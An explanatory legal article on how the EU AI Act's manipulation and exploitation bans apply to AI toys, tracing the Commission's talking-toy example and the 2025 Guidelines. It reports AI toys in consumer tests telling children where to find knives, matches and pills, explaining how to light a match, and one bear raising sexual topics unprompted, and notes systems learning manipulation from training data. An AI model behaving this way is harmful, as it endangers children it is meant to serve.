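# The European Commission's example of a talking toy that encourages dangerous behaviour, and what the AI Act bans

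## What the Commission said in April 2021

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems that companies may sell if they meet certain requirements, but Article 5 bans a short list of uses. When the European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, it illustrated one of these bans with a toy whose voice assistant encourages children to do dangerous things. Official and independent guides to the Act have repeated the example ever since, often as if it were part of the law.

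The Commission is the EU's executive and the only body that can formally propose EU legislation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), describes how a proposal becomes law. The draft goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Parliament and Council amend the text and must agree on one version before it becomes law, and they reach much of the compromise in informal talks. For the AI Act, this took about three years. The Commission's statements of April 2021 are therefore good evidence of what it intended its draft to do, but much weaker evidence of what the final law bans.

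### Four levels of risk

The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager compared the scheme to a pyramid when she presented it to the press (*Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*). Its broad base holds uses with little or no risk, such as spam filters, for which the Commission proposed no new rules. Above them are systems such as chatbots, where people must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. The next level up holds high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a mortgage. A company could put these systems on the market only if it used good data, documented how they work, informed their users, allowed for human oversight and met standards of security and accuracy.

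The few uses that the Commission wanted to ban altogether are at the tip. A company that persistently broke a ban would face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover. The Commission preferred this graded scheme to a voluntary label and to mandatory requirements for every AI system. Both were among the alternatives in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study that accompanied the proposal.

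Before the proposal, it was unclear whether the Commission would ban any uses of AI. It had set up an expert group in 2018 to advise it on AI, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that members soon described industry pressure that led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. The proposal contained four prohibited practices, the Act's term for uses of AI that it bans outright. Two concerned manipulation, and the others were social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, the live use of facial recognition and similar techniques by police in public places.

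### The toy in the press release

The toy example comes from the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the press release (IP/21/1682) that announced the proposal. Under the heading "Unacceptable risk", the Commission promised to ban AI systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods and rights. These included systems that manipulate people's behaviour to "circumvent users' free will", with the example in brackets of "toys using voice assistance encouraging dangerous behaviour of minors". The same sentence also lists social scoring by governments. At the press conference, Vestager explained social scoring with the example of a citizen who breaks traffic rules or pays the rent late, gets a poor score for it, and is then treated worse by the authorities or the bank.

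The nine-word example leaves unclear whether the toy's maker has to want the child to do something dangerous, whether anyone has to be at risk of real injury, and how the toy encourages the behaviour. Read literally, it would cover a plush bear that, because of a programming mistake, told a four-year-old to climb onto the stove. Neither of the proposed bans on manipulation uses the term "free will".

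The actual conditions are in the draft of Article 5(1), which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reproduce. Both of its points on manipulation applied to anyone who placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.

- **Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban,** covered a system that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" with the aim of materially distorting how someone behaves.
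- **Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban,** covered a system that exploits the vulnerabilities that a specific group of people have because of their age or a physical or mental disability, again with the aim of materially distorting how someone in that group behaves.

Both bans also covered only distortion that "causes or is likely to cause" physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. Each ban therefore required at least three elements: a particular method, a purpose, and actual or likely harm. The press release contains a hint of the harm but nothing definite about the method or the purpose.

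A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the articles but creates no duty by itself. In recital 16 of the proposal, the European Commission described subliminal components as ones that "individuals cannot perceive" and named children among the people whose vulnerabilities a system might exploit. It also wrote that such systems act "with the intention" of distorting behaviour, but that this intention could not be presumed where the distortion came from factors outside the system that its provider or user could not control.

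The two draft bans probably would not have covered the plush bear with the programming mistake, however bad its advice, because nobody built it to change what the child does. General product safety law would have had to cover it instead.

### Where the toy appears and where it does not

The European Commission used the example of a banned toy in its publicity, not in the proposal itself. The two draft bans on manipulation don't mention toys, and neither do recitals 15 and 16, which explain them. Toys do appear in recital 30, which lists them with machinery, lifts, medical devices and other products that already fall under EU safety rules. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product under those rules. The explanatory memorandum at the front of the proposal has a similar, shorter list that also includes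 toys. In both passages, toys are products that companies may sell once they have passed the required checks.

The toy is also missing from some of the publicity. The Commission's Questions and Answers from the same day, *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, lists "exploitation of vulnerabilities of children" and "use of subliminal techniques" as separate examples of banned uses and does not mention a toy. *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Commission policy paper addressed to Parliament, Council and other EU bodies, also separates the two and does not mention a toy. Both documents follow the structure of the draft article. The press release combined the two bans in a single phrase about free will, which made it hard to see which of them the toy was supposed to illustrate.

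At the press conference, Vestager wrongly presented the toy as an example of subliminal manipulation. She described the uses to be banned as AI systems that "use subliminal techniques to cause physical or psychological harm to someone", and gave the example of a toy that uses its voice assistant "to manipulate a child into doing something dangerous". Her verb is better than the one in the press release, because manipulating somebody implies a purpose and encouraging them need not. But a talking toy isn't subliminal, since the child can hear it. Vestager was probably combining two bans in one sentence to keep the speech short. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), a news report from the following day, uses the label in its headline and repeats her example of the toy.

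### The doll and the truck driver

On 23 April 2021, two days after the press release, the Commission's director for artificial intelligence, Lucilla Sioli, gave a fuller version of the example in a webinar at the Brussels think tank CEPS. One slide in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Sioli, 2021) has an example for each ban. The toy is a doll with a built-in voice assistant that gets a minor to take on more and more dangerous behaviour or challenges "in the guise of a fun or cool game". Sioli put it under the exploitation of children or mentally disabled people.

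For subliminal manipulation, she gave a different example, in which someone plays an inaudible sound in truck cabs to push drivers to drive for longer than is healthy and safe, and uses AI to find the frequency that works best on them.

Gabriele Mazzini, an official in the same department, used the same two examples in a talk at a machine-learning workshop on 10 May 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found them there. The European Commission's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an undated slide deck in the files of the Brazilian Senate, also includes them, with identical wording and headings, so they were evidently stock examples. In both decks the doll illustrates exploitation, not subliminal manipulation.

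The officials' version fits the 2021 draft, but Vestager's does not. The draft's manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques, which recital 16 ties to things that people cannot perceive, such as the sound in the truck. The doll works by talking. The child hears every word and knows that the doll has proposed a game, so the technique is not beyond the child's consciousness. The child may not notice the danger because the game disguises it, but that is deception, which the ban did not cover until Parliament and Council widened it.

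The exploitation ban fits the doll much better. The doll's owner is a minor, and the draft covered vulnerabilities due to age. Presenting a risk as a game works on children because they are young. The word "progressively" in the slides also matters, because a doll that encourages more and more dangerous behaviour is likely to get somebody hurt eventually. But the purpose is still missing from the example. Even in the longer version the doll only "encourages", so the reader has to assume that someone built or used it in order to change the child's behaviour. The exploitation ban would not help the truck drivers, because it was limited to age and disability, and nothing in their example suggests that they are anything but ordinary working adults.

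Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the examples "border on the fantastical", and they likened the one about the truck drivers to a cross between the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* and the EU's directive on working time. That criticism seems fair for the truck drivers, since the slides give no evidence that a sound of this kind exists. It is only half fair for the doll. Dolls that held conversations with children had been in the shops for years, but the motive for making a dangerous one is far-fetched. The officials pointed to no real doll designed to lead its owner into danger, and it is hard to see what a toy company would gain from making one.

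Before 2021, regulators' concerns about talking toys were mostly about privacy and security. *Towards a better protection of children's personal data collected by connected toys*, by the Ghent University researchers Milkaite and Lievens, describes how the dolls Hello Barbie and My Friend Cayla recorded children's voices, stored the recordings through various companies' services and could pass the data on to advertisers and analytics firms. The danger with Cayla came from people who might listen to the child or hack the doll to speak through it. Germany banned Cayla in 2017 as a concealed surveillance device, regardless of what it said to children. In the United States, the FBI warned parents about the security of connected toys with microphones, cameras and location trackers. Milkaite and Lievens also raised a concern closer to the Commission's example: Hello Barbie used AI to process what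 a child likes, dislikes and hopes for, and nobody knew how to assess the emotional bonds that children might form with such a toy.

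## How the example was repeated and changed

By the end of April 2021 the Commission had given out three versions of the toy example: the one in the press release, Vestager's spoken one, and the officials' slide about the doll. Most later retellings use the press release's wording, or a paraphrase that the European Parliament published in 2023, and put the toy under manipulation. The doll, which the officials had put more accurately under exploitation, mostly disappeared from later accounts. The German regulator that helps to enforce the bans now describes a toy much like it on its website.

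### Press reports and reprints in 2021

The first news reports used Vestager's version. On the day of the proposal, the Associated Press quoted her example of the toy. Just before the quotation, it listed manipulating behaviour, exploiting children's vulnerabilities and using subliminal techniques as unacceptable uses of AI. It didn't say which of these the toy illustrated, which was safer than treating the toy as subliminal manipulation, as Vestager had. The Law Society of Ireland followed her in that. It also kept her point that the ban targeted systems that cause physical or psychological harm, a condition missing from the press release.

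The press release spread through reprints. EUbusiness, an EU news site, published one on 26 April as *New EU legal framework for AI sets standards for trust* (2021). It repeats the Commission's passage on risk levels almost word for word, and still gives "toys using voice assistance encouraging dangerous behaviour of minors" in brackets as an example of manipulation that circumvents free will. The University of Oslo put a copy of the Commission's text on a course page. Both copies are faithful to the original, so they also omit the conditions in the draft article.

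### The European Parliament's paraphrase

In June 2023, shortly before settling its position for negotiations with the Council, the European Parliament published *EU AI Act*, an explainer for the general public. Its list of banned uses begins with "Cognitive behavioural manipulation of people or specific vulnerable groups" and gives the example of "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children".

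This line is easier to read than the Commission's phrase, but it is no closer to the law. Neither ban uses the term "cognitive behavioural manipulation". The words "specific vulnerable groups" come close to the draft's exploitation ban, so the line puts both bans under the label of manipulation. "Voice-activated" is a poor substitute for "using voice assistance", because a toy car that starts when a child shouts "go" is voice-activated but doesn't talk.

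Other organisations soon copied the page. The Lithuanian news site L24 has the earliest version, written before Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. *EU AI Act*, on the website of the Serbian journalists' association NUNS, is a copy from after the vote. Futuribles, a French organisation for the study of the future, cites a version dated 19 December 2023.

Parliament has kept the explainer reasonably current. It changed the wording that introduces the list from "will be banned" to "Banned AI applications in the EU", and added the date the bans began to apply, 2 February 2025. But the line about toys was the same in April 2026 as in June 2023, although the negotiators had rewritten both bans in the meantime.

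Further down its explainer, the European Parliament also lists toys under high-risk systems, which are legal. The two listings are consistent because the ban depends on what a particular system does to people, while the high-risk rules depend on the kind of product it is in. The Parliament doesn't explain this, so a reader could easily be unsure whether AI toys are legal.

### The Commission repeats the toy, then leaves it out

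The European Commission used the example again in December 2023, when Parliament and Council reached a political agreement. *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* still gives the toy as an example of manipulation that circumvents "users' free will". It describes the toy in the same nine words as in 2021, with "such as" in place of the brackets and "e.g.".

The Commission did change the rest of the sentence. The 2021 version mentioned social scoring by governments, while the 2023 version mentioned social scoring by "governments or companies", because the agreed ban was wider than the proposed one. The Commission left the toy example unchanged, even though the deal had also changed the conditions for banning a toy.

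The announcement that the Act had entered into force in August 2024 used the same phrase. The European Office of Cyprus republished the announcement as *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, and EUbusiness also reprinted it. Because the law was now finished, the phrase looked like a summary of what the EU had enacted, whereas in 2021 a reader could take it as a sign of what the Commission hoped to achieve.

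The Commission's more recent web pages do not mention the talking toy. In April 2026, its question-and-answer page *Scope and objectives* had a single entry for "Exploitation of vulnerabilities of persons, manipulation and use of subliminal techniques", with no example. In September 2026, the Commission's main page on the Act listed "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" and "harmful AI-based exploitation of vulnerabilities" separately, among nine bans. Eight have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. The page mentions toys only in its timetable for high-risk systems, where the rules for AI in products "such as lifts or toys" start on 2 August 2028.

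The main page is less vivid than the press releases but more accurate. The word "harmful" is vague, but it makes clear that manipulation alone isn't enough for a ban. The Commission still uses a toy as an example in the 2025 Guidelines, its non-binding guidance on the bans.

### Manipulation or exploitation

The bans began to apply in February 2025, and two summaries from that month put the toy under different bans. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025), a guide by an advocacy group that studies automated systems, lists "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behavior in children" as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques. It lists the exploitation of vulnerabilities separately, without an example. The wording about the toy is Parliament's, apart from the American spelling.

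AlgorithmWatch's use of the manipulation label is easier to defend than Vestager's was. The label was wrong when the Commission first used it, because the manipulation ban was then limited to subliminal techniques. The final ban also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so a toy that disguises a dangerous stunt as a game might now fall under it.

The toy still fits more naturally under exploitation. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*, a news report on the 2025 Guidelines, lists AI-based toys and other systems "designed to encourage potentially-harmful behaviour" under vulnerabilities related to age or disability. The word "designed" supplies the purpose that the press release lacked, but makes the ban look narrower than it is. Under the final text, a system can fall under the ban because of its effect on behaviour, even if nobody intended that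 effect.

The best short version is in *Prohibited practices*, a web page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) that follows the 2025 Guidelines. Its table of examples for each ban includes, under exploitation of vulnerabilities, an AI toy made for children that encourages "risky challenges likely to cause them significant physical harm". In one sentence, the agency identifies the AI system, the vulnerable group, the behaviour and the degree of harm. The challenges resemble the dares that the officials' doll of 2021 set a child. The agency also explains that a ban applies only if a system meets all of the ban's conditions, and that authorities have to assess each case separately.

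The same page also misstates the conditions for the exploitation ban. The English version, as it stood on 9 February 2026, lists four conditions for the manipulation ban and repeats them word for word for the exploitation ban. According to the repeated list, a system breaks the exploitation ban only if it uses "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which is a condition of the manipulation ban. The exploitation ban instead requires that the system exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the list doesn't mention vulnerability.

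A toymaker who relied on that list could wrongly conclude that a dangerous toy is allowed. For example, a toy that openly dares a six-year-old to jump off the garage roof uses no trick or hidden message, so it would seem to escape both bans. Yet the exploitation ban exists largely for people who are easy to influence without tricks. The mistake probably came from copying and pasting, because a paragraph just below the lists explains the difference between the bans correctly. It still matters more than a mistake on a news site would, because the Bundesnetzagentur will monitor compliance with the bans in the areas under its responsibility, including AI systems in radio equipment, as it announced on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A toy that connects by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth may well count as radio equipment.

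### The conditions that the short form drops

Both bans in the final Act apply only when an AI system materially distorts somebody's behaviour and significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. Retellings of the toy example differ in how many of these conditions they include.

| Retelling | Toy listed under | AI system | Distorted behaviour | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Society of Ireland, 2021 | Manipulation (subliminal) | Yes | "manipulate a child" | "physical or psychological harm" |
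| European Commission, 2023 | Manipulation | Yes | "manipulate human behaviour" | Only "dangerous" |
| European Parliament, since 2023 | Manipulation, including of vulnerable groups | Yes | "behavioural manipulation" | Only "dangerous" |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | Manipulation | Yes | "alter people's behavior" | Only "dangerous" |
| Gulf Times, 2025 | Exploitation | Yes | Only "encourage" | Only "potentially-harmful" |
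| Bundesnetzagentur, 2026 | Exploitation | Yes | In the list of conditions | "significant physical harm" |

The Commission and Parliament compare well in the table because it covers the words around the toy example as well as the example itself. Both mention the AI system and the manipulation only in that surrounding text, so the phrase that people remember and quote, about toys encouraging dangerous behaviour, includes neither.

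If the phrase didn't mention an AI system, it would cover a doll that plays one of ten recorded sentences when a child squeezes it. Such a doll could be dangerous, but a simple recording isn't AI, so any ban would have to come from another law. If the phrase left out the distortion of behaviour, it would cover a toy whose bad suggestion doesn't affect what the child does.

The retellings most often omit the condition of harm, and "dangerous" is a poor replacement for it. A nervous parent might call it dangerous for a robot to dare a child to eat a spoonful of mustard, but nobody would expect significant harm. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) criticises the threshold for excluding too much when applied to chatbots. He accepts that the Act covers significant harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent the damage from months of manipulative conversation with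 a chatbot, because each exchange seems insignificant on its own. Whether or not he is right, the threshold limits the bans, and a summary that omits it makes them look much broader than they are.

### Three misreadings

The Act does not name voice-assistant toys, but readers can get the impression that it does from respectable sources. *What happens when the toy talks back?*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, presents the regulation as "banning" these toys and then puts Parliament's words about them in quotation marks. A reader would assume that the quotation comes from the law. The commentary adds that the ban is critical because a consumer group had found that AI toys could tell children where to find dangerous household objects. The quoted words seem to cover such a toy, but whether Article 5 covers it depends on conditions that the quotation omits.

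Brookings also reports that the Act treats "any AI systems" used in education and vocational training as high-risk. Parliament's list includes education, but according to the European Commission, only certain tasks count, such as evaluating what students have learned. In both cases, Brookings presents a heading or an example from an explainer as a rule.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) correctly states that the Act "does not specify which technologies should be banned by name" but sorts them by what they do.

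The Act doesn't ban all talking toys, but at least one published version of the example implies that it does. *High Performance Computing and Computational Intelligence Applications with MultiChaos Perspective* (2022), a technical work with a short passage on the proposed law, explains the category of unacceptable risk with the sentence "Social scoring or AI-based toys with voice assistants are two examples." This leaves out the dangerous behaviour, so every AI toy with a voice assistant would be illegal. The EU would hardly have set a date in 2028 for rules on AI in toys if it had banned them. One sentence in a technical work doesn't show that the mistake is common, but it does show that omitting "encouraging dangerous behaviour" is enough to turn an example of a harmful toy into a ban on a whole kind of product.

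Readers could mistake the example for a description of a real product, although this misreading is not common, since it appears in none of these retellings. Vestager's wording in the Associated Press report, "It can be a case", was clearly hypothetical, but the later wording is easier to misread. In a list of banned applications, "Voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children" reads like a description of a product that regulators found in a shop and removed.

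## What Article 5 requires before a toy is banned

The final AI Act bans a toy that encourages dangerous behaviour only if the toy meets all four conditions of at least one of the Act's prohibitions. Other laws may still keep a toy off the market if it does not.

### The conditions of each ban

The manipulation ban and the exploitation ban share three conditions. Somebody must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. And what the person does as a result must significantly harm somebody, whether that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to do so.

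The bans differ in how the system influences people. The manipulation ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The exploitation ban applies only if it exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The manipulation ban also requires the distortion to work by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The exploitation ban doesn't require this. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the 2025 Guidelines, explain that this is because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions. Under the exploitation ban, an authority therefore doesn't have to show that a four-year-old would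 have weighed up the risks of climbing a bookcase without the toy's encouragement.

For a toy, these conditions mostly concern the company that makes it. Placing a system on the market includes selling it inside a physical product or giving it away as part of a business. Parents who use the toy for private purposes have no duties under the Act, but the company still does.

Parliament and Council changed the 2021 proposal in four places:

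| | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques (manipulation ban) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerabilities (exploitation ban) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Link to behaviour (both bans) | "in order to" distort it | "the objective, or the effect" of distorting it |
| Harm (both bans) | "physical or psychological harm" | "significant harm" |

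The change from "in order to" to "the objective, or the effect" matters most for toys. Suppose a doll's software has learned to give dares because they keep children playing. Under the draft, the company could have argued that it didn't build the doll in order to change children's behaviour, but under the final text the effect is enough. The wider list of techniques also matters, because it can cover the disguised dares in the officials' example. Adding social and economic situations makes little difference here, since the exploitation ban already covered children because of their age.

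Unlike the draft, the new wording covers financial harm, such as when a toy persuades a child to spend a parent's savings, but excludes minor injuries.

### Intention, outside factors and slow harm

Under Recital 29, neither ban requires the provider (the company that supplies an AI system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to intend significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. A toymaker therefore can't defend a dangerous dare by showing that it only wanted children to play for longer.

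The recital also limits what companies answer for, because it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that the company does not control. The 2021 draft had a similar exception, but the final recital describes these as factors that "may not be reasonably foreseeable" and that the company therefore cannot mitigate. This is an improvement, because a toymaker can foresee many things that it doesn't control. It could hardly guess that an older brother would imitate the doll's voice, but it can easily guess that a child's bedroom might have a tall bookcase.

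The final bans also cover effects, so lack of intent alone no longer exempts a company. In the 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission instead applies the exception to causation. When an authority assesses whether the system led to the harm, it disregards factors that the company could neither foresee nor control.

The harm may also be "accumulated over time", which matters for toys that do damage through repeated use. A doll that begs for one more game every night may never cause an accident, but a child who sleeps badly for a year because of it could still suffer significant harm.

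### The toy in the 2025 Guidelines

The Commission published the Guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are the most detailed official account of the two bans, and the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the bans.

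The European Commission's examples of exploitation due to age include an AI-powered toy that keeps children interested by encouraging them to complete "increasingly risky challenges". Children get digital rewards and virtual praise for climbing furniture, exploring high shelves and handling sharp objects. The toy exploits their natural curiosity and desire for rewards, and pushes them towards behaviour likely to cause them significant physical harm.

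This is recognisably the doll from the officials' 2021 slides, but the Commission has fixed the weakest part of that example, the company's motive. Here the dares keep the child playing, which toy companies do want. The description also covers every condition of the exploitation ban, so it is a much better guide to the law than the phrase in the press release.

The Commission's reading of three terms decides how far the ban reaches beyond this toy.

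To **exploit** a vulnerability means "objectively making use" of it in a harmful way. The word "objectively" puts the focus on what the system does rather than what the company intended. But a system doesn't exploit people just because it works badly for them. For example, the Commission considers an app that disabled people cannot operate to be inaccessible, but not exploitative.

**Material distortion** means a substantial effect on behaviour. The effect need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that the system is likely to cause it. Authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets, an approach the Commission takes from consumer law. For a doll sold for six- to nine-year-olds, they would consider how an average child of that age would react.

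Whether harm is **significant** depends on the case. The factors the Commission lists are how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, whether it builds up, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Injuries and serious effects on health count, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. Harm that is minor for an adult may be significant for a child.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. But it also recommends a precautionary approach when children or other vulnerable groups might suffer significant harm. Both sides in a borderline case about a toy could therefore cite the Guidelines in their favour.

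Besides the toy, the Commission thinks the exploitation ban can cover a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to make children play compulsively, and a system that imitates human emotions in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children. The attachment example may worry a company that sells a talking "best friend" more than the one about climbing furniture.

The ban does not cover AI toys, games and learning apps that help children learn or play, if they don't exploit children's vulnerabilities and are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company may also try to make its product engaging, as long as it respects children's autonomy and safety. It will be difficult to decide when engaging design becomes addictive, and the Guidelines give no number of hours or rewards at which that happens.

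### A doll that rewards climbing

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a doll that talks using a large language model, and has tuned the doll to keep children playing. The doll invites a seven-year-old to climb onto the sofa and gives her a star. The next day it offers two stars for climbing onto the kitchen table, and by the end of the week, ten for climbing to the top of the bookcase.

The exploitation ban probably covers this doll. The company has placed an AI system on the market. The doll exploits a seven-year-old's love of praise and poor sense of danger, both due to her age. She climbs a bookcase she would otherwise have left alone. A fall could easily break her arm or injure her head, so significant harm is reasonably likely even if she has not been hurt so far. The company could have foreseen the problem by testing the doll, whether or not it thought about bookcases.

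The manipulation ban fits less clearly. The stars are not subliminal, but the rising rewards may well be a purposefully manipulative technique, which the European Commission defines as one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. An authority would also have to show that the doll appreciably impaired the girl's ability to make an informed decision, and the company could argue that a seven-year-old had little such ability to begin with. The exploitation ban avoids that argument. It is also the ban the Commission would apply, because the Commission recommends it whenever a system targets a group that is vulnerable because of age.

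Changing one fact at a time shows how much each condition matters.

If the doll plays the same recorded dares in the same order whenever the girl squeezes its hand, she is in just as much danger, but neither ban applies because the doll contains no AI system. Both bans could apply if an AI system chose each recording based on how she had reacted to the last one.

If the doll offers stars for a harmless dare, such as hopping on one leg, it still uses the child's love of praise, and she still hops because of the doll. But significant harm isn't likely, and for that reason alone neither ban applies. The answer could change if she kept hopping for stars until midnight for months, because the harm would then come from the compulsion rather than the dare.

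A healthy 35-year-old man with a steady job who climbs the bookcase to earn ten stars from the doll lacks the kind of vulnerability that the exploitation ban requires. The manipulation ban protects adults too, but he understands the danger of falling, so the stars have probably not impaired his decision. If the doll falsely told him that the bookcase was bolted to the wall, it would be deceiving him about the risk, and the manipulation ban might apply.

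**A single stray reply.** The doll offers no stars and sets no dares, but once, when the girl asks how to reach the biscuits, it tells her to climb the shelves. She could be hurt just as badly as in the original case, but one bad answer is probably not a prohibited practice. The exploitation ban requires that the doll made use of her age, which is hard to argue here. Under the manipulation ban, the Commission does not count "merely incidental" manipulation as purposeful if the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. It takes a similar view of false statements that a language model makes by accident.

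The stray reply is the hardest variation, because a company can't check in advance everything a language model might say. The case against the company would be stronger if the doll gave the same advice to many children and the company knew but did nothing. The Commission reasons this way about systems that discriminate against poor people, saying that a company exploits their vulnerability if it knows about the discrimination and the likely significant harm but doesn't correct it.

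### Which objections the final text answers

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the draft bans required too much, because harm can build up without any single event serious enough to meet a threshold. Recital 29 of the final Act partly addresses this by including accumulated harm, but the harm has to be significant, which is a higher bar than the one they criticised. Krook has more recently raised a version of the same objection about chatbots, where each exchange looks trivial.

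Their objection to the intent requirement fared better. A ban on systems built "in order to" distort behaviour is easy to escape, because few companies would admit to that purpose and many would not have it. The words "or the effect" in Article 5 remove most of this problem.

They also pointed out that EU consumer law already prohibits much commercial manipulation, even when it causes no physical or psychological harm. The final Act keeps this overlap, and recital 29 describes the bans as complementary to consumer law. In the Guidelines, the European Commission replies that the bans also protect people outside commercial settings and cover more than economic harm, but it concedes that consumer law does not require the harm to be significant.

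The objection about consumer law is still a good one for many uses of AI, but it is weaker for the doll. The consumer rules that the Commission discusses concern decisions about buying things, not decisions to climb a bookcase. The exploitation ban therefore adds something to consumer law when a toy endangers children without selling them anything.

Unplanned manipulation remains a problem, mainly because the manipulation ban uses the word "purposefully". AI systems can learn to manipulate people without being instructed to. The Commission cites 2023 research by Carroll and colleagues to show that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from examples in its training data. It concludes that the ban can cover such a system even if no human intended the manipulation. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot that gets users to exercise without rest or water would fall under the ban if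 its provider had not taken appropriate precautions, whatever the provider intended.

That reading is sensible but open to challenge. "Purposefully" normally implies that somebody has a purpose, and a company facing a large fine would certainly argue this in court. It could also cite the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly. The exploitation ban doesn't contain the word, so the ambiguity matters less for children than for adults. Even so, a company whose doll gives dangerous advice occasionally, without any pattern, would have a good chance of escaping both bans.

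### Dates, fines and the changes of 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement came later. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* described the bans as enforceable since 2 August 2025 and reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the enforcement rules start to apply on 2 August 2026. Both dates have a basis in the Act, because its chapter on penalties began to apply a year before its market surveillance rules.

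The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 2021 proposal set the percentage at 6. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a small toy start-up does not risk €35 million. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a parent, can complain to the national authority.

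In its 2026 report, its first review of the list of bans, the Commission proposed no change to the manipulation or exploitation ban. Most of the member states that took part saw no need to amend the list, largely because there was so little experience with it. The Commission also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents and received 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than a tenth of which suggested new bans. It decided to keep watching AI companions and addictive design, but thought the two bans already covered the most harmful cases.

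The review found one potential gap, for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission concluded that neither ban covers these systems, since they "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". By the same reasoning, a doll that secretly recorded a child would not break either ban unless it also changed how she behaved, even though the recording would wrong her.

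*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, filled this gap by adding two points to Article 5. It did not change the wording of the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The new points have applied since 2 December 2026.

Unlike the older bans, the amendment includes a test for unintended outputs. If a system is not intended to produce the forbidden images, supplying it is illegal only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for toys would help with the doll's stray reply, because it would distinguish a freak answer from one that the company should have expected and prevented. The closest equivalent for toys is the Commission's non-binding advice on foreseeable harm and precautions.

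## How the test applies to AI toys on sale

Consumer groups and journalists have got several AI toys to give dangerous advice. But in the best-known cases, the toys answered a question or repeated a tester's words, while the doll in the Commission's example proposes the dares itself. This difference makes the exploitation ban hard to apply to those cases.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act would cover the same toys if their makers sold them in the EU, wherever those makers are based.

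### Kumma and the matches

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four, but one, a small plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to work. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on its screen.

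The researchers asked the toys about finding and using guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so the results show what they can say but not how often they say it.

The toys needed very little prompting to say where dangerous household items might be. When researchers asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block on the countertop, and advised getting help from an adult. It also gave locations for pills, matches and plastic bags. With the user's age set to five, Miko 3 told them where to look for matches and plastic bags. Grok refused most of the questions but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags.

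When a researcher asked Kumma directly how to light a match, it explained the steps one by one, but also said that matches are for grown-ups and told the researcher to "never play with matches alone". At the time, the bear was running a language model from Mistral instead of its default model from OpenAI.

Kumma was less restrained about sex. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it took up sexual topics that the researchers had mentioned and introduced new ones. The Commission's doll is dangerous because it escalates without being asked to, and Kumma did the same with sex, though not with matches or knives.

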